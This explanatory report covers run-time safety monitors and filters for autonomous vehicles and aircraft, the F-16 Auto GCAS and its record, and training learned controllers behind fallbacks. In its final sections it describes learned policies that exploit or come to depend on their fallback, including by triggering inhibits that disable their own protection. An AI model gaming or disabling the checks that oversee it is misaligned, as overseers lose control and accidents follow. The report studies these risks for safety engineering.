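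There were good reasons to distrust these networks. They compress a table of hundreds of gigabytes with some loss of detail, and they don't account for an F-16 having to roll before it turns. Most analysis of the system also covers two aircraft, not large groups. Mehmood and colleagues first flew the groups with the networks directly overriding the autopilot, then with the monitor checking that every sequence kept the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

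| Number of aircraft | Closest approach without the monitor (feet) | Closest approach with the monitor (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 |

With three aircraft and no monitor, the closest pair came well within 500 feet of each other, the threshold for a near mid-air collision. With four aircraft, the networks were safe without the monitor but took wide detours; with it, the aircraft flew closer to their intended paths. The 15 aircraft flying with the monitor formed a pattern similar to a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to do so.

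These results show that a monitor can make a safe system from two unsafe controllers, at least when it can predict the aircraft's motion almost perfectly. The study simulated a few symmetrical encounters, and the monitor predicted motion using a model of the same simulated aircraft. A margin of half a foot would give no protection with real sensors and wind. A single monitor also checked every aircraft's commands, so no aircraft flew unpredictably.

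In a separate test with seven simple robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for disturbances by calculating reachable sets, which took about 2 milliseconds. The robots had 28 variables and simple equations of motion, whereas the 15 aircraft had 240 variables and much more complicated equations. Mehmood and colleagues describe reachability calculations for large systems of that kind as currently intractable.

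Even without disturbances, the simulation requires considerable computation. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. One such laptop simulating 15 aircraft in turn would run less than four times faster than real time, so it could look about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Crossing the 90,000-foot circle takes nearly two minutes. Several processors could share the work, and a late answer is not dangerous because the stored sequence remains available. But if the monitor is often late, the primary controller will rarely be in control.

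### Barrier-based Simplex: a cheaper check

Barrier-based Simplex again uses a backup that designers prove safe beforehand, and the proof lets the monitor check commands in flight with very little computation. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) starts with a barrier certificate for the backup, a function *h* that is positive only in states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. The monitor uses the state and the proposed command to estimate *h* one cycle ahead from its present value and rate of change. It then subtracts the largest possible error in the estimate. The backup takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the machine is too close to the edge of the region where the error bound holds.

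For the vehicle, *h* = 20*d* − *v*², which is 400 at the start. Under full acceleration, *h* falls at 2,400 per second, so the estimate after 0.1 seconds is 160. The error is at most 2, so *h* will be at least 158, and the monitor allows the command. One cycle later, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −88, and the monitor rejects the command. Both decisions are correct and require only a few multiplications, with no simulation.

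Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, in which a neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels. To see how early the monitor intervened, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Across 100 runs, the monitor intervened about three cycles, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have broken its limit. That is enough warning only because the backup can correct the voltage quickly. The vehicle travelling at 60 metres a second would need a much earlier warning, because it takes six seconds to stop.

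They also searched for inputs that would make the neural network misbehave. In 100,000 starting states, they found eight, six and five such inputs for three versions of the microgrid. Each one made the network break the voltage limit when it ran alone, but none did with the monitor. A later paper, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, extends the method to machines that switch between modes of operation and to approximate models with a known error bound.

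### Correcting the command instead

A safety filter uses a barrier function to limit the primary controller's command instead of deciding who is in control. In every cycle, it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose *u* to minimise (*u* − *u*_des)², subject to *ḣ* + *kh* ≥ 0.

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under command *u*, and *k* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The barrier condition lets *h* fall no faster than *k* times its current value per second. The condition rarely matters far from the edge of the safe set, where *h* is large. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as the system nears the edge, and when *h* reaches zero it may not fall at all.

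For the vehicle, let *u* be its acceleration towards the wall, with negative values for braking. The distance falls at rate *v* and the speed rises at rate *u*, so *h* = 20*d* − *v*² changes at the rate −20*v* − 2*vu*. The barrier condition then becomes

*u* ≤ *kh*/(2*v*) − 10.

At 200 metres and 60 metres a second, *h* is 400. With *k* = 1, the largest permitted value of *u* is 400/120 − 10 = −6.67, so the filter makes the vehicle brake at 6.67 m/s². With *k* = 5, the limit is 2,000/120 − 10 = 6.67, so the vehicle may accelerate at up to 6.67 m/s². In both cases the primary controller commands 10 m/s², and the filter replaces that with the closest permitted value.

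A vehicle on a straight line has only one command, so the filter caps it. An aircraft has several, so the filter finds the combination that meets the barrier condition and is closest to the primary controller's commands. The aircraft might turn slightly instead of slowing down. For many machines, the barrier condition is linear in the commands, so the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

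The condition limits the command only if the rate of change of *h* depends on the acceleration. The distance to the wall, *d*, would not work by itself because its rate of change is −*v* whatever the acceleration. In every state in the safe set, at least one command within the machine's physical limits must also satisfy the condition. A function with this property is a control barrier function. For the vehicle, *h* qualifies because full braking keeps it constant.

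### Gentle and early, or abrupt and late

The choice of *k* determines how early the filter acts. The table compares two filters with the Simplex monitor from the running example. In each case, the vehicle is moving at 60 metres a second and the primary controller is commanding full acceleration.

| | Distance at which it first limits full acceleration (m) | Acceleration allowed at 200 m (m/s²) |
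|---|---|---|
| Filter, *k* = 1 | 300 | −6.67 |
| Filter, *k* = 5 | 204 | 6.67 |
| Simplex monitor | 192 | 10 |

If both filters take over at 200 metres and recalculate continuously, the one with *k* = 1 increases braking from 6.67 to about 8.6 m/s² over the first second. The one with *k* = 5 takes the vehicle from accelerating at 6.67 m/s² to braking at about 8.6 m/s² in half a second. The Simplex monitor switches from full acceleration to full braking between one cycle and the next. All three keep the vehicle from hitting the wall if the model is exact.

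A small *k* gives passengers a smoother ride and leaves more margin for model errors. But at 200 metres the vehicle still has 20 metres to spare, and a competent primary controller might have been about to brake anyway. For a combat aircraft that has to fly low, such early corrections would be nuisance activations.

A very large *k* is also dangerous, because the filter checks the condition at one instant and the machine then holds the command for a whole cycle. With *k* = 20 and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the filter would allow full acceleration in the first two cycles, after which a collision would be unavoidable. For this vehicle, *k* has to stay below about 10.

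### Switching and filtering compared

Switching causes chatter more easily than filtering does. In the docking simulations by Dunlap and colleagues, the switching monitor that simulated its backup kept alternating between the two controllers. The two filters did not, and they began acting before the spacecraft reached the edge of the safe set. Designers can reduce chatter in a switching system by latching the switch or by blending the two controllers' commands near the edge.

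Filtering needs more computation. Dunlap and colleagues averaged each method's computing time over 100 simulations and expressed it as a multiple of the fastest method's.

| How the system determines safety | Switching | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Formula worked out beforehand | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Simulation of the backup | 11.31 | 13.33 |

Simulating the backup takes far longer than optimising the command. Filtering takes more than three times as long as switching when a formula replaces the simulation, but only 18 per cent longer when the backup has to be simulated. A designer who already has to simulate the backup therefore saves little time by switching instead of filtering.

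All four methods kept the spacecraft within its limits, but the test was easy because Dunlap and colleagues chose limits that the thrusters could enforce from any permitted state. The constraint set and the safe set were therefore identical, and the simulations could not show how well each method avoids states that are within the limits but from which the spacecraft can no longer avoid breaking them. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where computing power is scarce, and filtering for physical tests and operations where the computer can run it, partly because filters handle several limits at once more easily.

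Switching is usually easier to prove safe than filtering. The proof needs a reliable yes-or-no test and a backup that keeps the machine in the safe set. A filter that uses a formula needs no backup controller, but its designers have to prove that every state in the safe set has a permitted command and that the software will find it in time. Filters are also harder to program. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes the more advanced ones as especially difficult to write by hand and to adapt to larger systems or new machines, and the programme's team built a software library to help.

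### When the filter finds no permitted command

Unlike a switch, a filter can fail because its optimisation problem has no solution. Suppose another vehicle is following closely, and a second barrier condition forbids braking harder than 5 m/s². At 200 metres, the wall condition with *k* = 1 requires braking of at least 6.67 m/s², so no command satisfies both. Raising *k* to 5 only postpones the conflict by about a quarter of a second, because stopping from 60 metres a second at 5 m/s² takes 360 metres. The vehicle was already outside the safe set for the two limits together, which nobody had checked in combination, although each condition was sound by itself.

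Mehmood and colleagues point out that a filter can become unsafe in this way, or because its software fails to solve a difficult problem well enough. Dunlap and colleagues plan for such failures with a series of fallbacks. If the filter is insufficient or develops a fault, a latched backup controller takes over and flies the spacecraft to a parking orbit. If that fails too, a last-resort mode tries only to prevent the loss of the craft, for example by pointing its solar panels at the Sun.

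A Simplex system always has a command to send, but when limits conflict, that command may satisfy one and violate another. With a vehicle close behind, a backup designed only to avoid the wall would brake at 10 m/s² and cause a rear-end collision. Designers can avoid this by calculating the safe set for both limits together. If braking is limited to 5 m/s², the formula is *h* = 10*d* − *v*², and a switch or a filter would have to begin slowing the vehicle at least 360 metres from the wall.

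## The F-16's ground collision avoidance system and its record

Auto GCAS has been in service since September 2014, so it has a record outside simulation, though that record covers only human pilots.

Automatic ground collision avoidance took a long time to reach the fleet. *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) describes work by the United States and Sweden on a system for the F-16 and the Swedish JAS 39. In autumn 1998 the team made 29 flights with more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and mountainsides. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, AFRL and NASA later completed 103 test flights on an F-16D and handed the work to the fighter programme offices in 2010.

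Fighters already had systems that warned pilots when they were about to hit the ground. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011) argue in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that these systems depended on the pilot to act, and that any further large fall in accidents would need a system that flies the aircraft out of danger itself. The student who passed out over Arizona in 2016 could not respond when a voice in his cockpit told him to pull up.

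### From terrain map to pull-up

In each cycle, the monitor uses the state estimate to project the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. It compares this path with the terrain heights beneath it, taken from a stored map and raised by a safety buffer. If the path stays above the raised terrain, the pilot keeps control. Otherwise, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It alerts the pilot when the recovery starts and ends, and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

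The height needed for a recovery plays the same role as the stopping distance of the vehicle approaching its wall. Suppose an aircraft with its wings already level dives at an angle *γ* and a constant speed *V*, and pulls up at *n* times the force of gravity. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the height it loses before levelling out is

(*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)].

The table applies this to a 5g pull at 200 metres a second (about 390 knots) and leaves out the time the aircraft takes to reach 5g.

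| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up (m) | Height lost in 1.5 seconds of waiting (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 134 | 150 | 284 |
| 60° | 480 | 260 | 740 |
| 90° | 910 | 300 | 1,210 |

An aircraft in the 60-degree dive can still recover at 500 metres above flat ground, but not at 450. If it is banked and needs a second to roll level, it loses another 173 metres before the pull-up begins. The monitor therefore needs the aircraft's attitude as well as its height and speed. The last column matters for the rule on early interventions, described below.

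### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked their requirements in an order that looks upside down. The system must first do no harm, then not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues give a generalised version of the list:

- **Do no harm.** A recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery or start one manually. The system must not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed.
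- **Do not interfere.** The system must not activate during landings. The pilot must be able to turn it off and choose the level of protection. The terrain data must be accurate and detailed enough to avoid nuisance activations.
- **Prevent collisions.** The system must start a recovery when the projected path meets the buffered terrain, and end it once the aircraft will clear the ground.

One reason for this order is that Auto GCAS is connected to the flight controls throughout every flight, while a pilot may never need it in an entire career. A fault that caused a sudden 5g pull in close formation could kill people when nobody had been in danger of hitting the ground.

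The other reason is that pilots can switch the system off. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, meaning a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably make pilots do so. Even a low rate of false fly-ups could therefore leave aircraft unprotected. If a fleet needed one genuine recovery in every 100,000 flying hours and the system produced one false fly-up in every 1,000, pilots would experience 100 false fly-ups for each genuine recovery, and most would experience only false ones.

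A system that intervenes less readily can therefore save more lives. If one version could prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions but a fifth of pilots flew with it off, it would prevent about 78 per cent, assuming those pilots were at average risk. A version that could prevent only 90 per cent would do better if every pilot left it on. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where a false alarm does little harm because passengers can take the stairs, but a missed detection may crush somebody.

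### How early is too early

To make "do not interfere" testable, the designers defined a recovery as nuisance-free if it began after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. They measured this with "time available", which is zero for a recovery started so late that it would just scrape the ground, and increases the earlier the recovery starts.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground with various dive angles, bank angles, speeds and g-loads, and each started an aggressive recovery when they reached their own limit of comfort. After each run, they rated the recovery's timing, their anxiety, and how precise and aggressive the manoeuvre had been. From these results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds of time available.

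In the 60-degree dive in the table, the aircraft loses 260 metres in 1.5 seconds. A recovery meets the criterion if it starts below 740 metres, but comes too late if it starts below 480 metres. The designers' allowances for errors in the map, the position and the predicted path must all fit within those 260 metres.

The same measure applies to the vehicle approaching its wall at 60 metres a second. It needs 180 metres to stop, so at 200 metres and constant speed it has a third of a second available before it must brake fully. The Simplex monitor first intervenes at 192 metres, with 0.2 seconds available. The gentler safety filter (*k* = 1) first limits full acceleration at 300 metres, with two seconds available, so F-16 pilots might well have called it a nuisance. However, a filter's first correction is much milder than a 5g pull, and people may tolerate it earlier.

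The criterion is based on pilots who knew they were testing recoveries and were watching the ground approach. A pilot busy with a target or a radio call might accept an earlier intervention, or might resent it more. The criterion is also a single figure, though pilots' limits presumably differed. But it gave engineers a number to design to, and they kept adjusting the system to fit it. According to Edwards Air Force Base, changes after 2010 to the predicted paths, recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot interface widened the protection and reduced the potential for nuisance.

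### Pilot settings and trust

The buffer causes the most trouble in low-level flight. A 50-metre buffer makes the recovery start about 0.3 seconds earlier in the 60-degree dive. In a 5-degree descent at the same speed, the aircraft loses only 17 metres of height a second, so the same buffer makes the recovery start nearly three seconds earlier, well beyond the 1.5-second limit. A pilot flying low to avoid radar would then get nuisance activations in the conditions where a real mistake leaves the least room to recover.

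Auto GCAS has two modes. "Norm" has buffers that are adequate for most flying, while "min" reduces them as far as possible for low flight and so gives less protection. A pilot who selects "min" accepts more risk for the sake of the mission, a choice the monitor could not make from the aircraft's state alone.

Hobbs and colleagues report from studies of F-16 pilots that being able to turn the system off also helped them trust it, as did its familiar manoeuvre. Training before flight and symbols on the head-up display made the system's behaviour easier to follow, and test pilots trusted it more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. These findings are about pilots' trust, which may not match how well the system works.

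### When the system must not act

Some of the requirements forbid a recovery even when the projected path meets the ground:

| Condition | Why a recovery could do harm |
|---|---|
| Failed subsystem | The monitor may be working from false information |
| Aerial refuelling | A sudden pull could hit the tanker |
| Landing | The pilot intends to reach the ground |
| Low speed | The wings cannot produce enough lift for the pull-up |
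| Very high angle of attack | Pulling harder could cause loss of control |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and beyond a certain point increasing it reduces lift. Lift also grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that can just pull 5g at 400 knots can pull only about 1.25g at 200 knots, barely enough to hold it level. The monitor's projection assumes a 5g pull, so at 200 knots it would predict a recovery that the aircraft could not fly.

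Under these conditions, a pilot who loses consciousness at low speed gets no automatic recovery, although the system is required to warn the pilot when the aircraft is too slow. The inhibits apply where one of the guarantee's premises does not hold. During landing the limit is wrong, and at low speed the backup controller no longer works as modelled.

A failed subsystem is the most dangerous case, because it could make Auto GCAS cause a crash. To roll the aircraft level, Auto GCAS needs correct attitude data from the inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's motion and attitude. If the reported attitude were wrong by 180 degrees, the recovery would roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS has a set of hardware and software tests, called System Wide Integrity Management, to guard against any single failure having such an effect.

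Hobbs and colleagues describe two simple software checks of this type. One monitors each component for a regular "heartbeat" signal and treats a missing signal as a failure. The other rejects data outside a reasonable range. Neither would necessarily detect a plausible but wrong value, such as a position one valley away from the true one.

### Counting saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page written after the technology reached the F-35 in 2019, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The most recent total comes from the manufacturer. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of Lockheed Martin Israel put it at 13 or more pilots and 12 F-16s in December 2026. The pilots can outnumber the aircraft because some F-16s have two seats.

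Chen's *美海軍啟動升級 F/A-18「超級大黃蜂」、EA-18G將加裝自動防撞系統* cites figures published in 2022 that already listed 12 F-16s and three F-22s as saved. Either the system saved no more F-16s in the next four years, or the people quoting that total have not updated it. In the same figures, the most common trigger for an automatic recovery is spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of which way is up.

Counting a recovery as a save means judging that the aircraft would have crashed without Auto GCAS. The system is required to record data about each recovery, and an analyst can use this data to show that the aircraft was heading for the ground and that Auto GCAS turned it away. The data cannot show whether the pilot would have pulled up in the last second. It is safe to assume that an unconscious pilot would not have, but this is less certain for a distracted pilot, especially because the system is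 designed to wait until little time is left. AFRL gives its total without a rule for deciding such cases.

Crash rates would be better evidence, but the available figures allow only a rough comparison. At about the time the system left the laboratory, Air Force Materiel Command reported that controlled flight into terrain, which means unintentionally flying a working aircraft into the ground, had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people since 1979. That is nearly three aircraft a year over roughly 31 years. The system made twelve saves in the twelve years after fitting began, or about one a year.

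There should have been more saves if the old rate had continued and the system had caught nearly every case. But the air force fitted the aircraft gradually, flying hours may have fallen, pilots may have crashed less often for other reasons, and the count may miss some recoveries. Neither figure is a rate per flying hour, so neither shows how much of any fall in crashes is due to Auto GCAS. Measuring that would require the number of ground collisions per flying hour for fitted and unfitted F-16s on similar missions.

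AFRL says on its page that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents, but Air Force Materiel Command gave the same figure as an aim before any squadron had the system. A test pilot at Edwards forecast that the rate of such crashes would drop "to nearly zero" once the whole fleet had it. These are predictions based on testing and analysis, and the number of saves does not confirm them.

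It also does not show how reliably the system works when needed, which would require counting the times an aircraft needed a recovery and did not get one. Even with no such failures, 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Testing gives a much larger sample. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, over places including Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada. If all of them worked, the same calculation puts the failure rate below 0.2 per cent, but only for situations like those the test team chose.

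### Crashes outside the count

A count of saves omits aircraft that had the system and still hit the ground. In such a crash, the pilot might have switched the system off or interrupted the recovery, an inhibit might have been active, or the position estimate or terrain map might have been wrong. The aircraft might also have got into trouble too low for a 5g pull to save it. Investigators need recorded flight data to tell which of these happened.

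Fatal crashes destroyed an F-16 from the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, in April 2018 and one from the Wisconsin Air National Guard in December 2020. The totals from AFRL and Lockheed Martin do not show what Auto GCAS was doing in either case, so they are not evidence that the system failed or that the crashes were of a kind it was never meant to prevent.

The date does not establish whether the Wisconsin aircraft had Auto GCAS. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* said that the Air National Guard's Block 30 F-16s, an older version, were expected to receive the system in 2020, so a Guard aircraft flying that December may or may not have had it.

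Losing satellite navigation could affect Auto GCAS, because the monitor needs the aircraft's position to look up the right part of the terrain map. The system might keep working for a time, since an inertial navigation system can still estimate the position, though with a growing error. The integrity checks would then have to stop automatic recoveries once the estimate became too poor to use. Stopping them too soon would leave the pilot without protection while dealing with the navigation fault, but stopping them too late might let the monitor compare the flight path with the wrong terrain. Investigators would have to establish whether a problem like this contributed to a particular crash, because it can't be inferred from the general design.

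### Slow adoption elsewhere

The F-35 was the next large fleet to receive the system. According to Lockheed Martin's page, the F-35 programme office estimates that Auto GCAS will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet.

The US Navy has moved more slowly. In 2018, Navy officials told the manager of the F/A-18 Super Hornet programme to pursue an automatic system, after a House committee's defence bill included a provision on the subject. According to Defense Daily, he said installation would not be difficult but testing could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". The Super Hornet already had software that compared its path with terrain and warned the pilot.

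According to Aviation Week, the request then went largely unanswered for years. In October 2024, an EA-18G Growler, the electronic warfare version of the Super Hornet, crashed near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that the Navy's 2026 budget request described Auto GCAS as an improvement that could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents in the previous two decades. In November 2025, the Navy asked industry for software to redesign the digital map computer, according to Everstine's *U.S. Navy Moves Ahead With Auto GCAS For F/A-18s, EA-18s*. By September 2026, the Navy was about to start installing the system on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

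The Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System is a system related to Auto GCAS for the Marine Corps' older Hornets. NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation command, traces it to several Hornet losses between 2010 and 2016 and to the F-16 pilots Auto GCAS had saved. Seapower's *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Pilots* explains that it uses the aircraft's altitude, speed and attitude to continuously predict its path over stored terrain. A test pilot quoted in The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) said it "flew like the simulator" whatever the terrain or flight profile. The Navy planned to field it in early 2026.

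Auto GCAS can be harder to retrofit to older aircraft. Taiwan's F-16s have analogue flight control computers, but the system needs to send its commands to a digital one. The air force therefore has to replace each analogue computer with a hybrid before it can install Auto GCAS. The new computer, its software and the wiring all need integration and testing, and Taiwan has had to wait for the Americans to develop the hybrid.

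Two incidents happened during the wait. On 8 December 2025, according to NOWnews (2026), a pilot passed out in a hard manoeuvre and his F-16 fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet. His wingman radioed him repeatedly until he regained consciousness and pulled up. The event closely resembles the one over Arizona in 2016, except that recovery depended on the pilot waking up. On 6 January 2026, another Taiwanese F-16, also without the system, crashed into the sea.

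Taiwanese pilots disagreed about the lessons of the second loss. Song Wen-hsi, a former test pilot, told NOWnews that Auto GCAS might have prevented several of the country's F-16 accidents. Huang Yang-te, a former instructor, warned against blaming this one on its absence. He said the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. His argument does not establish that the computer failed, but it identifies a weakness of any fallback that shares equipment with the aircraft it protects, because a single fault can both cause the emergency and disable the fallback.

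Two days after the crash, the defence minister said installation should begin by the end of 2026 and finish by the end of 2027. By October the ministry had put completion at the end of 2028, two years later than originally planned, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Taiwan had written to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster work. The Americans released new flight control software for testing in July and began delivering the modification kits in batches.

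Israel announced its purchase of the ground collision avoidance system in December 2026. JNS reports that the contract to fit it to the Israeli Air Force's F-16s is worth tens of millions of dollars and that the programme is moving into installation.

### From human pilots to a learned one

In principle, Auto GCAS could guard a neural network without any change to its calculation. Engineers could even make it more protective by enlarging its buffers, since the 1.5-second criterion was based on pilots' comfort and their trust in the system, neither of which applies to a network. But larger buffers would cause more unnecessary recoveries. Each one would interrupt the mission, and a sudden pull could endanger a human pilot flying alongside.

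Besides flying the aircraft, the pilot chooses between "norm" and "min", can interrupt a mistaken recovery, and can start one manually if the monitor misses a danger. Without a pilot, other software or a remote operator has to do these jobs. The inhibits also need attention, because a network might trigger them. If the monitor recognised a landing by the lowered landing gear, for example, a network that controlled the gear could disable its own protection without anyone intending it.

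The larger difference is that a learned policy could trigger the system more often. Human pilots try to avoid the ground and usually reach the edge of the safe set by accident. A learned policy avoids the ground only if its training produced that behavior. If training rewards low flight, and the fallback always prevents the crashes that would have discouraged it, the policy may learn to use the 5g recovery as a routine way to turn away from hills.

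If the 98 per cent figure were each recovery's independent chance of success, a record of 12 saves without a failure would be likely, with a probability of 78 per cent. A network that needed one recovery an hour would still crash about once every 50 hours. The true failure rate may be far lower, and many failures probably come from particular conditions, such as low speed, rather than from chance. A network could raise the failure rate by spending much of its time in those conditions, for example just below the speed at which the system stops offering a recovery.

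A neural network that triggered one recovery a minute would reach the flight tests' total of 1,600 in about 27 hours. In those recoveries, the network's policy would determine the dives, terrain and speeds, which the test team chose during the flight tests.

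## Training and flying learned controllers behind a fallback

The way engineers train a learned controller largely determines how often it needs its fallback. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to earn a higher score, called the reward, so the policy learns to avoid only what lowered that score during training.

During training, engineers can penalize the policy whenever the machine breaks a limit, or have a monitor override unsafe commands before the machine carries them out. With penalties alone, the machine has accidents while the policy learns, which matters little in simulation but rules out most training on real aircraft. A fallback prevents those accidents, but the policy then never experiences what the overridden commands would have led to.

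### How a policy comes to depend on its fallback

Suppose engineers train a policy for the vehicle in the running example, 200 metres from the wall and moving at 60 metres a second. They reward it for reaching the wall as soon as possible without hitting it, and they train with the Simplex monitor on. A policy that always commands full acceleration scores as well as any other, because the monitor brakes at the last safe moment. A policy that braked by itself at that moment would earn the same score, so training does not favour it. But if someone later turns the monitor off, the policy that always accelerates drives the vehicle into the wall at 87 metres a second.

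Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for this dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 policies in simulation. Some had to keep a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. Others had to dock a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions, from 100 to 150 metres away. The craft had to arrive at less than 0.2 metres a second and obey a speed limit that fell as it got closer.

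The docking experiments compared four fallbacks, which combined either switching or filtering with a safe set that came either from a formula or from simulating the backup controller. Ten policies were trained for each arrangement, using different random seeds, and then tested with the fallback on and off.

On the pendulum, most policies did equally well with the monitor on or off. Docking was harder. With one common learning algorithm and a switching monitor that simulated its backup controller, policies docked in two dimensions in 92 per cent of runs with the monitor on, but in only 34 per cent with it off.

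Policies trained with switching monitors that used a formula seemed to become less dependent on them, since they docked nearly as often with the monitors off. But a craft can speed most of the way and still dock. The table compares policies trained in four ways with the same algorithm, all tested on two-dimensional docking with the fallback off.

| Training | Runs that docked (%) | Average steps per run | Steps that broke a limit |
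|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no penalty | 47 | 261 | 132 |
| Penalty only | 68 | 759 | 1.1 |
| Fallback only | 83 | 230 | 155 |
| Fallback and penalty | 89 | 703 | 1.2 |

Policies trained with only the fallback broke a limit in about two-thirds of their steps once the fallback was removed, a larger share than for policies trained without protection. Adding a penalty of a thousandth of a point for each intervention, compared with one point for docking, almost eliminated the violations.

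The penalty did not always prevent dependence on the fallback. Penalised policies trained with the monitor that simulated its backup docked in two dimensions in 73 per cent of runs with the monitor active and 46 per cent without it. In three dimensions, they did about equally well either way. Some policies depended on the fallback while others, trained identically except for the random seed, did not. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that training with a fallback always carries a risk of dependence.

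They also tried recording the backup's command as though the policy had chosen it, so that the policy would learn the right response, but this worked badly. With the same algorithm, pendulum policies trained this way stayed within the limit for all 200 steps when the monitor was on, though it intervened about 28 times per run. Without the monitor, they lasted 65 steps on average.

### Penalties, filters and both together

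More recent experiments have found the same problem. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained policies to steer a simulated robot around obstacles to a goal, and tested each policy on 1,000 random courses. The fallback was a safety filter.

| Training | Success with the filter on (%) | Success with the filter off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | Not reported | 51.4 |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9 |
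| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |

With the filter removed, the policy trained with only the filter again performed worse than a policy that had never had one. Most of the improvement in how safely a policy acted without the filter came from the penalty. Training with both the penalty and the filter raised unfiltered success by less than a percentage point over the penalty alone, which could easily be chance. That gain grew to about four points when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. The filter also made training faster and prevented collisions during it.

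Yang and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid needing a filter in operation, partly because walking robots have noisy sensors and little computing power to spare. Their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without one. Failure in 7 per cent of runs would be unacceptable for a combat aircraft, but the combined training could still be useful with the filter left on, because the policy would have some chance of coping if the filter failed.

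A policy's record with the fallback on also provides some evidence of whether the policy depends on it. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a pendulum, a balancing cart and small drones, subtracting 100 points for each override. With one of their learning algorithms, the monitor never intervened in the test runs. Those runs would have gone the same way with the monitor off, so the policies did not depend on it in those situations, though they might in others.

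A fallback can also save training time. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* reports that some safety limits helped spacecraft policies learn by keeping the craft out of states irrelevant to the task.

### Accepting the dependence

Some researchers think a policy need not be safe by itself if its fallback will always be there. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider a perfect fallback, which overrides a command only if it would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. They prove that the best policy found by training behind such a fallback, when also used behind it, earns as high a long-run reward as the best policy that is safe by itself. For example, with the monitor on, the vehicle that always accelerates reaches the wall as soon as is possible without a collision.

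The result shows that, contrary to a common worry, overriding a policy during training need not limit how good the policy can become. But it holds only with a perfect fallback, which few machines have, and it does not cover how the policy behaves without one.

The robotics paper *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats the policy and its filter as a pair. The policy learns to choose tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, and the same filter has to be present in training and in use. *FAITH* (2026) describes a similar method with no safety term in the reward. Its filter is a neural network that learns from recorded experience, including earlier unsafe moments. A learned filter is hard to verify, so using one gives up one of the main reasons for having a fallback.

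A fault in the fallback is also more serious when the policy depends on it, because a policy that often needs the fallback is more likely to need it while it isn't working. Hobbs and colleagues meant the fallback to add to existing confidence in the primary controller, and a policy that can't fly safely without the fallback provides little such confidence.

Before flight, engineers can check whether a policy depends on its fallback by running it in simulation with the fallback off and counting violations as well as completed tasks. They would have to repeat the check after each retraining, which may be frequent. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team trained a new kind of neural network for live autonomous flight within six months, whereas training in an earlier fighter programme could take years.

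### An F-16 built to fly experimental software

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran that earlier programme, Air Combat Evolution. The programme used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16D that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program the jet, which first flew in 1992, to respond to the controls like a different aircraft. According to Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*, an upgrade added a system that lets them load autonomous control software and change it between flights. A test pilot on board monitors the software and can turn it off and take over at any time.

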